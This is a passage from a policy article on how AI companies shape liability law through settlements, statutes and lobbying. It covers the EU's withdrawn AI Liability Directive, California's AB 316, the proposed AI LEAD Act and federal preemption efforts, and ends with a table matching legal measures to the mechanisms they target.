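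The directive also leaves out many AI disputes, including those over libel, discrimination, copyright or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included some of these. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. A rejected job applicant might have used both rules.

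In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the proposal would overlap with the product directive and the AI Act. A European in Derek Mobley's position now depends on national law and existing EU rules on discrimination and data protection.

### Writing the rule into a statute

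Legislators can answer a legal question before any company can choose the case that decides it. California did this on a small scale with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An employer, for instance, can't escape a claim by saying that its software rejected an applicant by itself.

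AB 316 rules out one argument before a court could accept it, but leaves every other defence in place. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else. The law also leaves open whether a chatbot is a product, so OpenAI can continue to argue in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service.

The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would do much more. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over unsafe designs or missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, such as the $100 cap in Jane Doe's case. States could keep stricter rules. As far as public reports show, Congress hadn't passed the bill by early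 December 2026.

Companies can still settle selectively after a statute passes, because judges have to interpret it, as they did the family leave law in Albiston's study. They would have less room to choose which cases courts decide first if Congress answered specific questions in the statute, as California's AB 316 does. If Congress instead imposed a general duty to design AI "reasonably", courts would have to decide what that means, and companies could again settle the cases they expected to lose.

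Federal lawmakers could also move the rules in the companies' favour by overriding state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but this one gave the companies a powerful ally in the Justice Department, which has its own permanent lawyers.

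In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI, while leaving states free to enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. It said that training models on copyrighted material was lawful, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. No general override appears to have become law by early December 2026.

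The effect of an override would depend heavily on its wording. The 2025 proposal exempted laws that apply to everyone, so a family could probably still have sued for negligence, but the proposal might have blocked AB 316 because that law applies only to AI. An override without that exemption could end most chatbot injury cases at once, which no company could do through settlements.

### Do the companies have more influence over legislators?

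AI companies have advantages in a legislature that they lack in court. They can donate to politicians' campaigns and meet them in private, while a judge has to hear both sides and usually explain the decision. A bill can also fail because nobody schedules a vote. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue the developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

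The companies and their investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

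Settling with a grieving mother can end her lawsuit, but it doesn't stop other parents from calling their senators. The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws after governors, attorneys general and child safety groups from both parties had objected to it. Florida legislators also let a bill to protect the makers of driver-assistance systems die in committee. Companies seem better able to block or weaken new legal duties than to win protection from existing ones.

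The effect of blocking a bill depends on the area of law. Many injury claims can continue even if Congress does nothing, because they rest on negligence, which courts can already apply to chatbots. But a rule that forces companies to disclose safety tests or lets users avoid arbitration usually needs a statute, so blocking the bill preserves the company's advantage.

Companies may also ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Lemley and Noti-Victor, who note that Facebook and OpenAI have both publicly invited regulation, want legislators to be suspicious when a large company asks for rules, to consult widely and to consider temporarily exempting small companies. They are most sceptical of rules that keep new companies out altogether, such as proposals to restrict open-source AI.

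### The case for leaving settlements alone

Most people who sue want compensation, and settlement provides it sooner. A family with a 60% chance of winning $1 million should probably take $600,000 now instead of risking a loss and a legal bill. A law that made them keep litigating to set a precedent would use their case to benefit strangers. Public test cases avoid this objection if the family is free to refuse and the fund covers what they give up.

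Secrecy can also increase a victim's settlement. Leslie Bailey, a lawyer who opposes secret settlements, told the Senate committee that defendants sometimes "pay a premium for secrecy". If a company would pay an extra $200,000 to keep its safety tests private, a ban would make the tests public but cost the family that money. The California interviews suggest that the loss is usually small, but they concerned employment disputes. An AI company facing thousands of claims over the same model may value secrecy far more than an employer with one accuser. Some victims also want privacy, and California lets them keep their names secret.

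One case suggests that secrecy isn't always necessary for a good settlement. After a portable folding crib killed 16-month-old Danny Keysar in 1998, his parents learned that the manufacturer had already settled three similar cases in secret. They refused to keep quiet and received $3 million in a public settlement just before the trial. Few families could take that risk, though, and the committee chose the case to support its bill.

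More liability could also fall hardest on small developers. A $500,000 legal defence would use up half the budget of a company that spends $1 million a year. Jing argues that copyright owners gain little by suing a startup with no money. The same should hold for many injury claims, but an insurer or investor may still demand expensive precautions before anyone sues. Exempting small companies would help them but disadvantage the people they injure, and Character Technologies was itself a startup when Sewell Setzer died.

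Forcing courts to decide more cases could also produce worse law. An early ruling may rest on a technology that changes within a year, or on poor arguments by an inexperienced lawyer, and other judges may follow it for decades. This risk is a good reason to keep first rulings narrow. It does little to justify letting defendants decide when courts may rule, since the companies can already get early rulings when it suits them.

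### Which measure targets which mechanism?

| Measure | Mechanism it targets | Where it exists or who proposed it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on concealing hazards | Secret evidence | Florida; proposed in Congress and New York | Plaintiffs rarely object to secrecy |
| Limits on secret settlements | Secret evidence | California, for harassment and discrimination | Companies can settle before a lawsuit begins |
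| Right to refuse arbitration | Removal of claims from court | Federal law on sexual harassment and assault | The company can still settle |
| Early appeals | Settlement before a binding ruling | Federal courts; the EU has a broader procedure | Delay, and rulings on limited evidence |
| Refusal to vacate rulings | Erasing a loss | Federal appeals courts, with exceptions | Some cases settle later |
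| Narrow first rulings | Broad rules won against weak opponents | *Kadrey v. Meta* | Later claimants must argue the question again |
| Public test cases | Choosing which case makes the law | Britain and Australia | Suits legal questions, not disputed facts |
| Review of deals that affect competition | Raising competitors' costs | American drug settlements; Lemley and Noti-Victor propose more | Misses licences bought without a lawsuit |
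| Fee-shifting and statutory damages | The cost of suing | Civil rights and copyright law; Illinois | Strong claims settle, and awards can be excessive |
| Disclosure duties and presumptions | The company's control of evidence | EU, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Excludes libel, discrimination and copyright |
| Liability rules in a statute | Making law through selected cases | AB 316; the proposed AI LEAD Act | Companies can lobby, and courts must interpret the result |
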